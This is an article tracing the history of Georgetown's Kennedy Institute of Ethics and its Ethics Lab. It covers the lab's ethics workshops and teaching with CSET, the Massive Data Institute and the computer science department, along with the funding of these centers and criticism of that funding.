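# The Kennedy Institute of Ethics and Georgetown's technology policy centers

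## The Kennedy Institute and Georgetown's technology centers up to 2019

The Kennedy Institute of Ethics is an ethics center at Georgetown University, a Jesuit university in Washington, D.C. It opened in 1971 to study moral problems in medicine, and its scholars helped create the field of bioethics. Since the 2010s, part of the institute has turned to data, software and artificial intelligence, mostly through a small team called Ethics Lab. Georgetown meanwhile set up several technology policy centers in its other schools, including the Center on Privacy & Technology (the Privacy Center), the Massive Data Institute (MDI) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

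Some of the institute's ties to these centers are joint projects staffed by both. Others consist only of one person holding posts at both or of shared membership in a network, neither of which shows that the two worked together.

### The institute and bioethics

André Hellegers, a Dutch-born professor of obstetrics who came to Georgetown in 1967, founded the institute with the support of the family of Joseph P. Kennedy Jr., according to the Kennedy Institute of Ethics' *About the Institute*. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, puts the initial grant at $1.35 million. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* gives the original name as the Kennedy Institute for the Study of Human Reproduction and Bioethics. The name reflects Hellegers's specialty, as does the institute's early structure. In 1974 it had a Center for Bioethics, a Center for Population Research and reproductive biology laboratories.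 Hellegers wanted ethicists, doctors, scientists and demographers to work together on problems he thought too broad for any one discipline.

In *A Center on Digital Ethics*, Georgetown's provost later credited the institute with the basic text of the field, annual intensive workshops, and day-to-day service in health care organizations. The text is *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by the institute's scholars Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. In its approach, called principlism, clinicians test a decision against four principles: respect for autonomy (the patient's right to decide), beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. These principles can conflict. When a patient refuses a transfusion that would save their life, autonomy favors respecting the refusal and beneficence favors giving the transfusion, so the clinician still has to weigh them. Principlism provides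 a shared vocabulary for this weighing that doctors, lawyers and theologians can all use.

The institute spread that vocabulary through its Intensive Bioethics Course. According to Georgetown University Library's *The Kennedy Institute of Ethics*, it has run the course since 1975, at first for health care professionals and soon also for philosophers, policymakers and hospital chaplains. The institute also formally established the world's first library devoted to bioethics in 1973. It then produced a running bibliography, an encyclopedia covering more than 300 terms and topics, and, in 1978, an electronic database of the literature.

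Robert Veatch, who later directed the institute, was an ethics consultant in the case of Karen Ann Quinlan. In 1976, her parents won the right to refuse life support on her behalf. Georgetown now has a separate center for clinical ethics, the Pellegrino Center for Clinical Bioethics, which grew out of a center that Edmund Pellegrino, another former director of the institute, set up in the early 1990s.

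The institute helped found bioethics along with others. Its reading list, *KIE History*, includes Albert Jonsen's *The Birth of Bioethics* (1998), which gives special attention to both the institute and the Hastings Center, a bioethics research center that opened in New York in 1969. Bioethics had gone from a text to a course to a job inside hospitals, and Georgetown's leaders had that sequence in mind when they turned to technology. The provost imagined a day when organizations would routinely employ digital ethicists, as hospitals employ bioethicists.

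### Ethics Lab and how it works

Ethics Lab grew out of teaching experiments by the philosopher Maggie Little. While she directed the institute, it ran a series of undergraduate courses that borrowed from the design studio, according to the Kennedy Institute of Ethics' *Maggie Little, BPhil, PhD*. Students made tangible objects as well as writing papers, and outside experts judged the results several times a semester. One course was called "The University as a Design Problem."

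Sources give different starting dates for Ethics Lab. The Georgetown Voice's *Ethics labs, ivory towers, and the philosophy of change* (2020), a feature in a student magazine, gives 2012 and calls the lab an offshoot of the institute. Ethics Lab itself gives 2014. Georgetown University's *Ethics Lab* dates the first classes to 2012, so the courses probably came before the formal team.

The team of philosophers and designers teaches its own courses and runs workshops for outside organizations. In fall 2018, for example, it ran one for the Harvard University Privacy Tools Project, a group of computer scientists who study how to analyze large datasets without exposing the people in them. The team also practices what it calls embedded ethics, in which its staff join another professor's course and write exercises tied to that course's material. Embedded ethics began as a pilot, the Engaging Ethics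 Initiative, with money from Paul and Chandler Tagliabue. Faculty applied for funds to develop an ethical question that had come up in their teaching, and the pilot reached courses as different as environmental chemistry and privacy law.

Ethics Lab used the method in a two-hour workshop in Seattle in early 2019 for teachers and practitioners of interaction design, including designers from Amazon and Home Depot. Its account, *Designing with ethics at IxD19 Education Summit*, describes each stage.

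1. *Naming the values.* Each participant wrote down the values of their employer, of their profession, and any personal values that the first two had missed. Groups then sorted and named the results. This was harder than it sounds, because a word like "convenience" may stand in for some deeper value that nobody has stated.
2. *Taking a concrete case.* The lab introduced Amazon Key for Home, a service that combined a smart lock, a home security camera and online shopping so that couriers could leave parcels indoors. Participants drew the delivery as a storyboard from several points of view and noted which values the technology already favored.
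3. *Criticizing the design in small groups.* Each group chose four values worth promoting, its "value bank." Its members then walked through a chart of the service step by step, one as the customer, others as the courier, an Amazon shareholder or a designer on the product, and marked where the service helped or hurt the chosen values.
4. *Recommending something.* In the last minutes the groups pointed to places in the design process where a designer could act on these concerns.

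The third stage is the most important, because a designer who considers only the customer may not notice that a feature can improve one person's security while reducing another's privacy. A camera that lets a customer watch a delivery, for example, also films the courier. Ethics Lab uses a related exercise, stakeholder mapping, in which students chart who holds power over a problem and who feels its effects before they propose a solution. Kyla Fullenwider, who taught a Georgetown course called Design for Democracy, moved the mapping earlier in the course so that it could shape her students' research, as she explained in Ethics Lab's *"Design for Democracy" students interrogate relationships of power, vulnerability, and trust*.

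Ethics Lab's method differs from principlism in that it asks participants to supply the values, whereas Beauchamp and Childress start from four fixed principles. This suits a field with no settled code, and Ethics Lab argues that new technology calls for help in building ethical frameworks as well as advice on existing ones. The drawback is that the result depends heavily on who takes part.

The Seattle recommendations were also modest. Participants most often proposed focus groups and prototype testing, which gather more opinions about a product. Because they spent the last stage looking for openings within the design process, they had little room to ask whether the product should be sold at all. The Georgetown Voice raised the same worry about the whole field, writing that technology companies mostly ask ethicists to fix problems in their programs and seldom to consider whether the programs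 should exist.

The lab's funding adds to that worry. Little told The Georgetown Voice that the lab ran on "soft money," donations it had to keep raising, and past donors included Silicon Valley investors and Facebook's chief financial officer. Karen Stohr, a Georgetown philosopher, welcomed the funding of research on data ethics but warned that money influences which questions get studied, even when nobody intends it. In *Translating Ethics Into Action*, the lab lists institutional funders that include the Gates and Sloan foundations, Omidyar Network, Schmidt Futures and Mozilla.

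For its early years, Ethics Lab reported working with over 650 students and more than 30 faculty partners inside other courses, and with nearly 20 outside organizations in three years. A report on its first three years also counted 68,357 Post-it notes. These figures measure activity, but not whether anyone reasoned or designed differently afterward.

### The "Ethics in Big Data" project

The record suggests that a group other than the Kennedy Institute ran Georgetown's earlier project on the ethics of data.

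The project brought together researchers from Georgetown, Purdue, Virginia Tech, the Stevens Institute of Technology and the Association of American Geographers. The National Science Foundation paid for its main event, a workshop on privacy in large-scale research held at Georgetown in April 2015. In *Ethical Reasoning in Big Data*, the 2016 book that came out of the workshop, Collmann and Matei thank Georgetown's senior vice president for research for sponsoring the project, and the provost and the dean of the McCourt School of Public Policy for helping to sponsor the workshop. They do not name the institute as a sponsor or list any participant as belonging to it. An earlier paper by members of the team, *Using Ethical Reasoning to Amplify the Reach and Resonance of Professional Codes* (Tractenberg, Russell and colleagues, 2014), lists its Georgetown authors at the university's medical center.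 Individual members may well have known the institute's scholars, but nothing documents any involvement by the institute itself.

Its ideas still appeared in the team's main product, a "privacy matrix" for researchers planning a study. The grid sets the contexts that data can come from, such as government, commerce or federally regulated science, against five values: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, social justice and trust. A researcher goes through the cells and asks, for example, how a leak of government records would affect the autonomy of the people in them. The first four values are those of Beauchamp and Childress, but principlism was widely used in research ethics by 2015, so the overlap is evidence of their textbook's influence rather than of a partnership.

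The workshop participants did not reach agreement. Some held that research with big data raised few new problems and that existing reviews were enough. Others answered that computer scientists with little experience of the rules that protect research subjects were starting to study people, and that institutions should examine such projects case by case.

Georgetown University's *Ethics in Big Data* also states that the project "helped inspire" MDI's creation. Another version of the same page, Georgetown University's *Ethics in big data*, describes MDI's creation only as an opportunity to build the project's consultations into the new institute. Georgetown announced MDI in 2013 as part of a new policy school, well before the workshop. Early conversations in the project may have contributed to the plan, but the workshop and the book cannot have. This history gives the Kennedy Institute no role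 in MDI's origin.

### The 2019 initiative and the university network

Georgetown's effort to connect its technology work began with its alumni, according to Provost Robert Groves. In Georgetown University's *Tech and Society Week, April 4-8*, written in 2022, he recalled conversations from about six years earlier with graduates at information and data companies. They said their firms were inventing features without any useful ethical framework and spending too little time on possible harms. They also reminded the university of what the Kennedy Institute had done for medicine.

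Georgetown created the Initiative in Technology and Society, now the Tech & Society Initiative, to link existing centers across its campuses. The initiative was new in March 2019, when *Georgetown Announces AI-Focused Center* (Friedman, 2019) described CSET as part of it. Little was a founding co-chair, according to Ethics Lab's *Maggie Little*, so someone from the Kennedy Institute's circle helped run the network from the start. An early joint project under the initiative's name paired Ethics Lab with Georgetown's computer science department rather than with a policy center. With a grant from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, they wrote ethics exercises for three programming and algorithms courses, according to Ethics Lab's *Mozilla Responsible CS Grant*.

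The same month, Georgetown joined the Public Interest Technology University Network (PIT-UN). Public interest technology is a loosely defined field that combines technical skill with public policy. Its promoters modeled it on public interest law, which had developed a generation earlier. The Ford Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and the think tank New America launched PIT-UN with 21 colleges and universities, and New America manages it. Members promised to develop interdisciplinary courses, create clinics and fellowships, help graduates into public interest careers, support faculty and share data on results, according to the Ford Foundation's *Higher education, philanthropy and public policy sectors unite in new push*.

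Campus Technology's *Colleges Form Network to Support Public Interest Tech* (2019) reported that Georgetown was leading the network, but the Ford Foundation listed Georgetown only as one of the 21 charter members. The foundation's example from Georgetown was law students who wrote privacy laws with engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its example of embedded ethics came from Harvard.

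PIT-UN also pays for projects. Its first grants, made later in 2019, totaled $3.1 million. CSET's *Public Interest Technology University Network Receives $3.1 Million* lists Ford, Hewlett, Schmidt Futures and four others as the funders. In one early project, Georgetown built a platform for case studies with Howard and Stanford universities. Georgetown as a whole is the member, so membership alone does not connect the institute to any other center.

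The centers have different funders and purposes. Bisnow's *New Center at G'town Law* reported that the Ford Foundation funded the Privacy Center at its start. MDI came with a $100 million gift from the businessman Frank McCourt Jr. that created the McCourt School, according to Higher Ed Dive. CSET began with $55 million from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organization. The table includes two later centers for reference.

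| Center | School | Founded | Main funder | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy Institute of Ethics | University-wide | 1971 | Kennedy family | Bioethics and practical ethics |
| Ethics Lab | Kennedy Institute | 2012 or 2014 | Donors and foundation grants | Ethics courses, exercises and workshops |
| Massive Data Institute | McCourt School of Public Policy | 2013 (announced) | Frank McCourt Jr., through the gift for the school | Data science for public policy |
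| Privacy Center | Georgetown Law | 2014 | Ford Foundation | Privacy and surveillance law |
| CSET | Walsh School of Foreign Service | 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Security and emerging technology |
| Center for Digital Ethics | University-wide | 2022 | Philanthropic gifts, including for professorships | Research and teaching on digital ethics |
| Knight-Georgetown Institute | University-wide | 2023 (announced) | Knight Foundation and Georgetown | Technology research for policymakers |

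Georgetown University's announcement of PIT-UN, *Technology for Public Good, Reducing Harm Aim of New University Network*, lists the university's own work in the field. It names MDI, CSET, the Privacy Center, Ethics Lab and several other programs, but not the Kennedy Institute. Georgetown University's *Ethics Lab*, an entry in a university database, lists the lab under the institute, so the lab's projects are formally the institute's too. Still, the omission limits what those projects can show about the institute as a whole. A workshop that Ethics Lab's philosophers and designers ran with CSET is evidence about a small, donation-funded team, but not about the institute's other scholars, its library or its bioethics course, unless they also took part.

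## CSET's founding and the joint workshops on AI ethics, 2019 to 2021

CSET and Ethics Lab ran one documented project together, a series of three workshops on AI ethics for people starting careers in technology policy. The workshops ran from March 2020 to May 2021. CSET was then a new and unusually well-funded research center with many staff from intelligence and defense. Ethics Lab did most of the ethics teaching.

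### Open Philanthropy's founding grant

Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown $55 million over five years to start CSET in January 2019, and explained its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected governments to face growing demands to act on AI, and thought the outcome would depend on how well officials understood the technology. It also worried that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority. A country can lead in AI and still suffer accidents, or what the foundation called emergent effects, which arise from a whole system rather than from any one part. Its examples were arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a state attacks for fear of losing its weapons if it waits.

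Much of Open Philanthropy's case for funding CSET rested on Jason Matheny, the center's first director. He had run the US intelligence community's research agency, and the foundation believed he combined government experience with unusual attention to the risks of new technology. It wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. It also worried that the risks of advanced AI were still speculative, so it might be too early to give useful advice, and that CSET might lead to premature, harmful regulation by drawing attention to AI. The foundation still called the grant an excellent bet within its "hits-based" approach, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes.

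When Georgetown University announced CSET, it promised that the ethical implications of new technology in international security would be "a key focus" and that the center would draw on Georgetown's strengths in ethics. It also said that its commitment to ethics had helped it win the center ahead of other leading universities.

Open Philanthropy listed three main goals for CSET: assessing technology around the world, writing reports and briefings for policymakers, and preparing people for policy jobs. The list did not mention ethics. The foundation also listed seven of Matheny's founding colleagues, none of whom came from an ethics center. They included a CIA specialist on Chinese technology, a former chief judge of the military appeals court and a scholar of cybersecurity. CSET therefore had good reason to look elsewhere in the university for help with the promised focus on ethics.

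### Later funding and leadership

Matheny left for the White House in March 2021, and Dewey Murdick, CSET's founding director of data science, succeeded him. Open Philanthropy continued its support with a new three-year grant that August, and CSET announced that its total funding for 2019 to 2025 had passed $100 million. By then the center had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports.

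CSET put the 2021 increase at $42 million, whereas Open Philanthropy lists grants of $8 million in January and $38.92 million in August. Open Philanthropy's three grants total $101.92 million by its own figures. CSET's other early backers included the Hewlett Foundation, which paid for a program on AI and cybersecurity, according to the foundation's *Georgetown University*. It made a smaller grant to the center in 2024. The table lists these sums alongside the grant that paid for the workshops.

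| Awarded | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $55,000,000 | Starting CSET, over five years |
| October 2019 | PIT-UN | $85,991 | Workshops by Ethics Lab and CSET |
| November 2019 | Hewlett Foundation | $2,000,000 | CSET's CyberAI program, over two years |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $8,000,000 | General support |
| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $38,920,000 | General support, over three years |
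| October 2024 | Hewlett Foundation | $275,000 | Support for CSET, over one year |

In CSET's *2023 Annual Report*, Murdick said that the center would diversify its funding. CSET's *Funding Policy* now lists Google's charitable arm and the Musk Foundation as donors of $1 million to $10 million each, and Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia as donors of smaller amounts. Open Philanthropy is still the only donor above $10 million. CSET says it sets its research agenda based on policymakers' questions and its own staff's judgment.

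Murdick led CSET until September 2025, when Helen Toner became interim director, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*. Toner had helped found the center after working as a research analyst at Open Philanthropy. CSET still called her interim in April 2026, but its staff page, *Helen Toner*, now lists her as Executive Director. CSET's funder, Open Philanthropy, became Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025, as Coefficient Giving (2025) announced.

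### Criticism of CSET's ties to effective altruism

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a 2023 article in Politico, described CSET as part of a network of think tanks and fellowships that Open Philanthropy funded. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation was close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Many effective altruists give priority to the threat that future AI systems could pose to human survival.

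Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that this focus would draw lawmakers away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and loss of privacy. She also feared that experts backed by Open Philanthropy would push for government licenses to build advanced AI. She argued that only a few companies could meet the terms, including OpenAI and Anthropic, two AI developers with financial ties to Moskovitz or the foundation. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the founding grant to CSET for Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board by 2023.

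CSET's spokesperson, Tessa Baker, replied that the center kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. She added that some of its researchers had stressed AI's real-world harms as well as long-term risks. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said that many grantees did not share the foundation's concerns about catastrophe, and he denied that financial interest motivated the foundation or the people it funded.

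Politico showed that CSET depended heavily on one donor, but it gave no example of that donor changing a CSET report. The licensing proposals Politico described came from people at other organizations, including Matheny, who by then ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. In 2019, Open Philanthropy had itself worried that CSET might bring on regulation too early. The argument about attention is harder to answer, because a funder can shape a field by choosing whom to support, without changing any reports.

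A later complaint concerned staff who moved into government. While at the White House, Matheny used a law that lets agencies borrow experts from universities to bring in Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan helped design limits on the export of advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic later supported. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected to such arrangements in general, arguing that borrowed AI experts might serve their organizations' funders.

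Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. The Washington Examiner conceded that ties to CSET did not mean the center or its donors dictated anyone's views.

### The grant for the workshops

Maggie Little, Ethics Lab's director, and Matheny won $85,991 from PIT-UN, the university network Georgetown had joined that spring. The figure comes from Georgetown University's *Georgetown Hosts First Public Interest Technology University Network Conference*. A second Georgetown team, from the law school's technology institute and the Privacy Center, won $36,000 in the same round for a project on teaching law and computer science together. The Kennedy Institute had no announced role in that project.

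The $85,991 workshop grant equaled about 0.16% of CSET's $55 million founding grant. The comparison is limited because the first grant paid for a few workshops and the second for a whole research center, but it shows how small the joint work was beside CSET's main business. The workshops dealt with bias and surveillance, two of the harms that critics accused Open Philanthropy's network of neglecting. They offer CSET some defense against that criticism, but a weak one, because PIT-UN paid for them.

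In CSET's 2021 funding announcement, Murdick named PIT-UN among the center's supporters. He almost certainly meant the workshop grant, because CSET had reported it as one of PIT-UN's first awards and no other PIT-UN grant to the center is on record. The $85,991 grant is well above the $2,500 minimum for CSET's current donor list, but the list omits PIT-UN, possibly because CSET shared the grant with Ethics Lab.

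*GEOU Embedding Ethics for Career Training in the Governance of AI* (Little and Matheny 2020) describes a plan for workshops with about 35 participants from three programs. About 20 were to be fellows and analysts at CSET. Roughly eight would come from TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, and ten from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which runs a similar fellowship for scientists. The grant came to about $2,460 for each planned place. More than half of the intended participants already worked at CSET, one of the two organizers, so the series was partly staff training. When the pandemic moved the workshops online, the organizers also invited students from a new master's program in law and technology at Georgetown Law.

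Little explained the workshops' purpose at a 2020 panel, which Ethics Lab described in *Public Interest Technology & Responsive Government*. She said that government leaders have to decide whether to use new technologies before anyone has agreed on ethical norms for them, and that the workshops gave future officials practice with such decisions.

### Bias in hiring

The first workshop, on March 6, 2020, was about how to make AI systems more just. The philosopher Elizabeth Edenberg opened with a talk on AI and justice. Small groups then discussed a case about hiring software, which the workshop team had written using details from real products. A hiring system that learns from a company's past choices, for example, can repeat any prejudices behind those choices, even if nobody programs it to consider race or sex. Ethics Lab summed up the lesson by describing AI systems as "opinions embedded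 in math." The session ended with a look at the wider social setting in which employers use such tools.

Ethics Lab did not report what the groups recommended. CSET seems to have had a small part in the teaching at this stage, since Matheny spoke of workshops "led by the Ethics Lab."

### The drone swarm

CSET contributed more to the second workshop, held online on November 20, 2020. CSET's director of analysis, Igor Mikolic-Torreira, developed the case with Mark Hanin, a postdoctoral fellow at Ethics Lab. In their scenario, the United States has sent forces to the Middle East. US Central Command, the military headquarters for the region, asks for permission to use a new weapon, a swarm of hundreds of drones that can identify, track and attack targets on their own. No such swarm existed at the time, according to Ethics Lab. The case drew on lethal drones that people fly remotely and on small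 autonomous swarms that carry no weapons.

Hanin began with an overview of the ethics of risk and uncertainty. In decision theory, people face risk when they can estimate how likely a bad outcome is, and uncertainty when they have no good basis for an estimate. The swarm involves both. On a firing range, testers could measure how often it mistakes a truck for a tank. They would have much less evidence for predicting how it would behave in a crowded town, or whether rival states would respond by building their own swarms.

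The participants then split into groups, which met in video breakout rooms and worked on a shared online whiteboard. Each group charted the main risks and uncertainties, identified the values behind its analysis, and recommended whether to allow the swarm and on what conditions. The groups raised the danger of civilian deaths and worried that using the weapon would set a bad international precedent.

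Suppose a group proposes, as a condition, that a human approve every strike. This could protect civilians and would make someone accountable for each attack, but it would also slow the swarm down. Commanders may want the swarm for its speed, since a slower weapon could leave American troops exposed for longer. More data about the drones would not settle that conflict, so the group has to make its values explicit. It has to decide how much extra danger to soldiers it would accept to reduce the danger to civilians, and then defend the answer to people who weigh the two differently.

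The case also gave participants more room to refuse than Ethics Lab's Seattle workshop had, because they first had to decide whether to allow the weapon at all.

Two visitors from Georgetown Law commented on the exercise. Mitt Regan, a co-director of the school's national security center, observed that the law of armed conflict already contains ethical standards and that applying it takes ethical judgment, which implies that officials cannot leave the ethics to the lawyers. Anna Cave, the center's executive director, asked participants to take a longer strategic view. She reminded them that naval commanders, diplomats and technical experts would each see the request differently, and that real policymaking has to accommodate them all.

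Ethics Lab praised the groups' recommendations as creative but did not publish them, so nobody outside the workshop can tell whether most groups would have approved the swarm or whether the discussion changed any minds.

### Facial recognition at home and abroad

The fullest record of what participants thought comes from the last workshop, on May 7, 2021. Hanin again introduced the ethics. Dahlia Peterson and Emily Weinstein, research analysts at CSET, then spoke about surveillance technology in other countries, including its use during the COVID-19 pandemic and the problems it raised for US foreign policy. A case followed, but Ethics Lab did not name its author.

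In the case, the police department of a large, multi-ethnic American city wanted to subscribe to a private company's facial recognition database to fight crime, and it needed the city council's approval. Participants advised the council by completing one of two sentences, "Yes, but only if" or "No, and here's why."

Those who leaned toward approval asked for ethics training for officers, written policies limiting how the police used the system, and strong oversight. Opponents pointed to bias in AI systems, wider social inequality, and a lack of good practices. They also doubted that adequate forms of accountability existed yet, so the two sides disagreed partly about whether rules could work. Ethics Lab did not say how many participants took each side.

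The organizers then changed the client to the government of a large, non-democratic country, which asks the same company for help with public safety. The technology is much the same, but the safeguards participants had just proposed depend on institutions such as an elected council that can refuse a request or cancel a contract. Participants discussed how the political setting changed the ethical problem and how hard it is for governments to monitor and control exports of surveillance tools. The second scenario made good use of the partnership because it combined Ethics Lab's questions about values with CSET's knowledge of foreign technology policy. None of the named presenters came from the Privacy Center, Georgetown's main critic of police face recognition.

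### Evidence of results

Everyone quoted in praise of the workshops had helped organize or teach them. Hanin called the series "a great concept study" in how sustained work across disciplines could help future policymakers build skills. Mikolic-Torreira said it had been particularly valuable for CSET's researchers because it brought people of different backgrounds together to discuss concrete questions. His opinion deserves some weight, since he knew the work those researchers did afterward, but he had also helped write the drone case.

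The stated aim became more modest over time. New America's *$3.1 Million Awarded to Grow Field of Public Interest Technology* (2019) described the goal as giving people who make AI policy "an actionable commitment to its socially responsible use." Little and Matheny later wrote of deepening participants' awareness of ethical complexity and helping them form connections across programs. The organizers could have tested the later aim with a simple survey before and after the series, and the original aim by asking fellows a year later whether they had handled any decision differently. Neither Ethics Lab nor CSET appears to have published results of either kind, or even attendance figures.

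In an online library of teaching materials, the only quality assurance Georgetown University lists for the content is that a member of the team that made it vouched for it. This is common for course materials, but it is not an outside review.

In April 2021, a month before the final workshop, CSET published its own guide for policymakers, *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* (Baker, 2021). James Baker, the former judge on CSET's founding team, wrote that existing law left large gaps on how, and whether, to develop and use AI ethically. He argued that law can compel people, while policy only encourages and ethics only guides. The workshops covered similar questions, but the timing alone does not show that they influenced him, and he had his own long experience of military law.

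The organizers had promised workshops that others could copy, and they released the project's materials under a license that allows noncommercial reuse. There is no public record of another institution running the workshops. Ethics Lab described the May 2021 session as the last in the series, and neither it nor CSET appears to have announced a second series.

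## Ethics teaching with the Massive Data Institute, and the Privacy Center's separate course, 2019 to 2024

Ethics Lab began working with MDI around the time it planned its workshops with CSET. They first worked on the ethics of sharing government records, and later added ethics to MDI's program for student researchers. The Privacy Center studied many of the same technologies during these years, apparently without Ethics Lab. In 2022 it stopped using the term "artificial intelligence."

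### The data-sharing workshop

Administrative data are records that governments and other organizations keep to run their programs, such as tax returns, school enrollments and benefit claims. Researchers want them because surveys have become more expensive and fewer people answer them. But people usually hand over this information to pay a tax or get a service, with no thought of joining a study. For example, a researcher who links a city's housing records to hospital records might learn whether rent assistance keeps people healthier, but the link could also reveal a tenant's illness to the housing agency.

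On September 27, Ethics Lab brought 15 lawyers, computer scientists, policy researchers and philosophers to Georgetown for a day to discuss such problems. The workshop was part of a Georgetown-wide project funded by the Sloan Foundation, according to Ethics Lab's *The Ethical Implications of Data-Sharing*. Elizabeth Edenberg, who later opened the first CSET workshop, and Maggie Little addressed the group. In short exercises, participants set out their ideas visually so they could sort them and notice gaps.

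Ethics Lab gave the meeting's day but not its year, which was almost certainly 2019. The lab's *Real-World Collaborations* places what seems to be the same meeting in fall 2019, and Baruch College's *Elizabeth Frances Edenberg* lists her as teaching in New York from fall 2020. The lab passed the group's recommendations to the ADRF Network, which promotes access to administrative data and its ethical use in social science.

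Ethics Lab named neither MDI nor the 15 experts in its account of the day. The best evidence of MDI's involvement is a white paper, *Ethics of Administrative Data Sharing*, which the McCourt School of Public Policy presents as joint work in *New Publication from Ethics Lab and MDI*. The paper advises data providers (such as a state agency), researchers who request data, and the intermediaries between them on which ethical issues to address first. It also proposes core values for data sharing and recommends ways to develop rules the public could trust.

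The school credits the paper's views to scholars in data science, ethics, law and policy, nearly the same mix of fields as at the workshop. The paper therefore probably grew out of the workshop. If so, MDI helped produce it, whether or not MDI staff attended the workshop.

MDI and the Kennedy Institute had already had contact over data ethics two years before the workshop. In November 2017, MDI and a University of Pennsylvania group held the ADRF Network's first conference at Georgetown, with funding from Sloan. The network's *2017 Conference Program* (2017) lists Little, then the institute's director, as the keynote speaker on data ethics. A keynote is a much smaller commitment than a joint paper, but this one involved the institute's own director.

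It is unclear which Sloan Foundation grant paid for the workshop. The closest match seems to be a grant for a dozen Georgetown conferences on administrative data, whose planned topics included data ethics. In 2019, Sloan also gave $597,792 for an MDI project to improve the census with state records. Georgetown's Beeck Center, a social innovation center, thanked Sloan for its support in *Accelerating Sharing of Data* (2019).

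### The MDI Scholars pilot

The two collaborated most closely later, in the MDI Scholars program, where undergraduate and graduate students work with researchers on data science and public policy. Lisa Singh, a computer scientist who directs MDI, had been trying to bring ethics into her students' technical discussions and found that it raised difficult questions. She worried that her field was moving so fast that researchers were forgetting that "data represent people," as quoted in the McCourt School of Public Policy's *McCourt School’s Massive Data Institute and Georgetown’s Ethics Lab partner*. Because MDI reached so many students, she thought it would be negligent not to teach them about the harm data can cause. She took the problem to Little, a longtime friend.

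As an Ethics Lab Fellow, Singh had also worked with the lab's staff on an exercise for two of her data science courses. Ethics Lab's *From “just” data scientists to data scientists for justice* describes the exercise. Her undergraduates studied an experiment, published in 2014, in which Facebook altered what users saw to find out whether seeing happier posts would lead them to write happier ones. The students drew a timeline of the study and marked the ethical questions at each stage, including whether users had really consented. Her graduate students then did the same for their own projects, including both the decisions they had already made and those still to come.

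The pilot with the MDI Scholars applied the same idea to research already under way. At an opening session, the students identified the ethical considerations in their own projects. Another session followed near the end of the semester, and Ethics Lab's staff held office hours for students who wanted more help. McDonald wrote in *MDI Scholars Program Partners With Ethics Lab* that the students also reviewed good practice and discussed case studies. At the end, they added an "ethical considerations" section to the posters presenting their findings.

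One student, Alicia Gopal, was using tax data to study how certain government and nonprofit programs affect wages. Gopal listed four things to consider: privacy, who files taxes, who participates in the programs, and how someone might misuse the data. The question of who files is technical as well as ethical. People with very low incomes often do not have to file a tax return, so they may be missing from the records. If a program mainly helps such people, a study based on tax returns could miss much of the benefit, and officials might cut the program. Little hoped the students would learn to notice this kind of link between a design choice, here the choice of dataset, and its ethical effects.

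Bernardo Medeiros's project combined several kinds of data to improve predictions of forced migration. Medeiros worried about how "bad actors" might use the models, since the people whose movements the models predict are often vulnerable. A more accurate forecast would help an aid agency put food and shelter along a likely route, but it would also help an armed group intercept people on it. The researchers would therefore have to decide who may see the forecasts, how detailed to make them, and whether to delay their release.

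The pilot almost certainly took place in the 2023–24 academic year. Neither account has a date, but the McCourt School calls Singh a 2024 award winner, and Medeiros was due to graduate in 2024.

Singh and Little were both delighted with the results, and Little said the students' drafts had become much more sophisticated by the end. She was judging her own team's work, but she was comparing actual drafts. The posters also give outsiders something to inspect, which the CSET workshops did not. A poster section on ethics can still be a formality, and Kate Wojtkiewicz, a postdoctoral fellow at Ethics Lab, warned against ethics "bolted on to the side" of a project. Neither account gives an example of a student changing a dataset, a method or a research question after the first session, which would show that the teaching had affected the research. Singh wanted researchers to ask whether they should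 run an analysis at all, but there is no report of a student dropping one.

The organizers planned to continue over the summer, formalize the partnership, find grants and extend the approach to research across Georgetown. There is no sign that the expansion or the grants had come about by 2026. The news listings that Ethics Lab kept in late 2025 and April 2026 mention neither, but they contain little of any kind after fall 2024, so the work may have continued without an announcement. The Massive Data Institute did receive money for other purposes, announcing $4 million from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation in November 2024 to improve access to data for health equity research.

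### Computer science and the undergraduate program

Ethics Lab's work with the computer science department lasted longer. It began with exercises for three courses under the Mozilla grant, and Ethics Lab's *Embedded Ethics Program* now lists seven courses, including artificial intelligence, data privacy and introductory Python. Ethics Lab's *Probing the Biases and Ethics of Machine Learning* describes one exercise that used a hiring tool built by Amazon, which turned out to discriminate against women. Amazon says it never used the tool.

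Students worked through six stages of the tool's design, from defining its objective to measuring its performance, and looked for ways bias could enter at each one. At the data stage, for example, the hiring records may consist mostly of men. At the objective stage, the designers may decide to look for people who resemble past hires. The exercise is useful because better data would fix only the first of these problems.

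Ethics Lab also incubated an undergraduate program in Technology, Ethics, and Society. An alumna and her husband gave $10.5 million to the wider effort, according to Georgetown University's *$10.5M gift supports efforts to prepare ethical technologists and policymakers*. Of this, $500,000 went to Ethics Lab to plan the program and teach five courses, $5 million to a professorship, and $5 million to financial aid. The lab had reason to expect demand, since its early courses, such as Social Media and Divided Democracy, had always attracted more students than they could take.

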